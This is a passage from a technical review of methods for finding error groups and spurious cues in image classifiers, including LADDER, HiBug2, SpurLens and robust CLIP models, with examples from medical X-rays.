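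On real models, SAIA found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. Changing the image tests this reliance more directly than Barlow's correlations do. However, SAIA measures changes in a model's score and doesn't look for groups of errors. CLIP might give teachers outside a classroom a lower score and still label them correctly.

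Other systems look for errors directly. *HiBug2* (2025) generates attributes, tags the photos and searches combinations of tags. It reports about 500 error groups for CLIP, and accuracy drops of up to 64.6% on groups that it had predicted would be difficult. The 64.6% is a maximum, so it is little guide to how well a typical prediction does. *GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, extends the approach to models that detect or outline objects. It combines a language model's suggestions with evidence from particular parts of the image, so its descriptions can include a location, which removes one advantage of heatmaps. It then tests each suggestion statistically.

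Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, give the language model a better starting point. They use Moayeri and colleagues' method to map the classifier's activations into an image-text space, then compare the averages for correct and wrong answers:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[ \pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{correct} \right] - \mathbb{E}\left[ \pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{wrong} \right]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the classifier's activations and $\pi$ is the map. They retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences closest to $\Delta$ from captions or medical reports, and GPT-4o proposes attributes based on these sentences. They test each proposed attribute by checking whether the error rate is higher on images that match it poorly. The language model receives only text, and using it cost about $28 in total.

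Language is especially useful for describing relations between objects. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and LADDER identified this arrangement from captions. This would probably be harder for Barlow because each neural feature is an average over the whole image. A "yellow" neuron and a "red" neuron would have about the same values whichever box was on the left, so Barlow could detect the arrangement only if some neuron responded to the two boxes together.

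Multimodal models can also share the faults they are meant to find. *SpurLens* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the vision encoder of one such model, Qwen2-VL, and found that these classifiers depended on spurious cues for some classes. A multimodal model that recognises hummingbirds partly by their feeders could wrongly report a bird in a photo of only a feeder.

### Medical images

The public robust networks were trained on ImageNet, so their neurons may not respond to anything a radiologist would name. Their features can still be useful. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) froze the features of five robust ImageNet networks and a standard one, then trained a new final layer for each to detect fractures in X-rays. On unaltered images, the robust networks were 97.6% to 99.2% accurate, compared with 93.5% for the standard one.

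Orthopaedic surgeons marked the important regions in 69 X-rays. The most strongly highlighted 5% of each saliency map covered 17% to 33% of the marked points for the robust networks and 10% for the standard one. Random highlighting would cover about 5%. The networks had different architectures, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. Najafi and colleagues didn't name individual features or look for groups of errors.

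Another option is to train a robust network on medical images. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) did this for photos and scans of the retina. The networks' gradients guided an image generator to show how a given retina might look with a different diagnosis. This is similar to a feature attack, but it changes the score for a diagnosis rather than the activation of a single neuron.

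The work on finding error groups in medical images uses image-text methods instead of robust features. Jain and colleagues studied X-rays labelled as having no effusion (fluid around the lungs). X-rays taken from front to back made up 38% of these but 55% of the classifier's errors. With an overall error rate of 12.6%, this implies error rates of about 18% for front-to-back X-rays and 9% for the others. The SVM flagged mostly front-to-back X-rays.

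The direction of an X-ray affects the whole image, so a heatmap can't show it. The cause of the errors is also unclear, because the two directions differ in both image quality and patient health. Back-to-front X-rays are usually sharper, but patients have to be well enough to stand for them.

LADDER found that classifiers missed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) more often in patients without a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Such a classifier could do worst on patients who haven't yet been treated. LADDER also found biases related to age and breast implants from patient records, and others from image-file headers, which record technical settings. Robust features can't capture this information unless it visibly affects the image. On the medical collections, Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER identified known error groups 50% more precisely than earlier methods.

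### Robust image-text models

It is possible to make CLIP itself robust. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used an existing method called FARE, which trains a new image encoder $\phi$ to give attacked images the same vectors that the original encoder gave the unaltered ones:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta) \right\|_2^2 \right]$$

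The new vectors stay close to the old ones, so CLIP's original text encoder still works with them. Starting from a grey image, a recognisable version of a photo could be rebuilt from its robust CLIP vector, while ordinary CLIP produced only noise. The same method could also generate an image from a phrase. In a test of which of two images looks more like a third, one robust model matched people's choices 90.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the original. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes the text encoder robust too, which allows more of a caption's words to be recovered from its vector.

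Robust CLIP models could combine the strengths of the two approaches. An analyst could fit Jain and colleagues' SVM to robust CLIP vectors, find the caption that best matches the SVM's direction $w$, and then change a photo along the gradient of $w \cdot \phi(x)$ to see what that direction looks like. If the caption mentioned grass but the photo filled with fence wire, the analyst would know to distrust the caption. Croce and colleagues tested their models on image similarity, image search and the detection of unsafe images, so it's unclear how well this would work for diagnosing errors.

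### The missing comparison

*Domino* noted in 2022 that researchers hadn't systematically compared methods, including Barlow, for finding error groups in images. Later, Jain and colleagues compared their method with Domino, Rezaei and colleagues compared theirs with both, and Ghosh and colleagues used Domino and another clustering method, Facts. None of these comparisons tested robust features, so the choice of attribute source has to rest mainly on how the methods work.

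Robust features have the clearest advantage for small visual patterns that nobody thought to list, such as the stitching in Barlow's baseball rule. ImageNet-X would probably put missing stitches under "pattern" or "partial view", and a caption search would find them only if a caption mentioned stitches. Sparse autoencoders share this advantage, but someone has to train one for each model, while robust ImageNet networks are already available.

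Jain and colleagues' celebrity portraits would be a good first test because the researchers introduced the problem deliberately. An analyst could build Barlow trees for the age classifier and count how many photos in the worst leaves show older women or younger men. If both methods flagged the same number of photos, the result would be directly comparable to the SVM's 89%.
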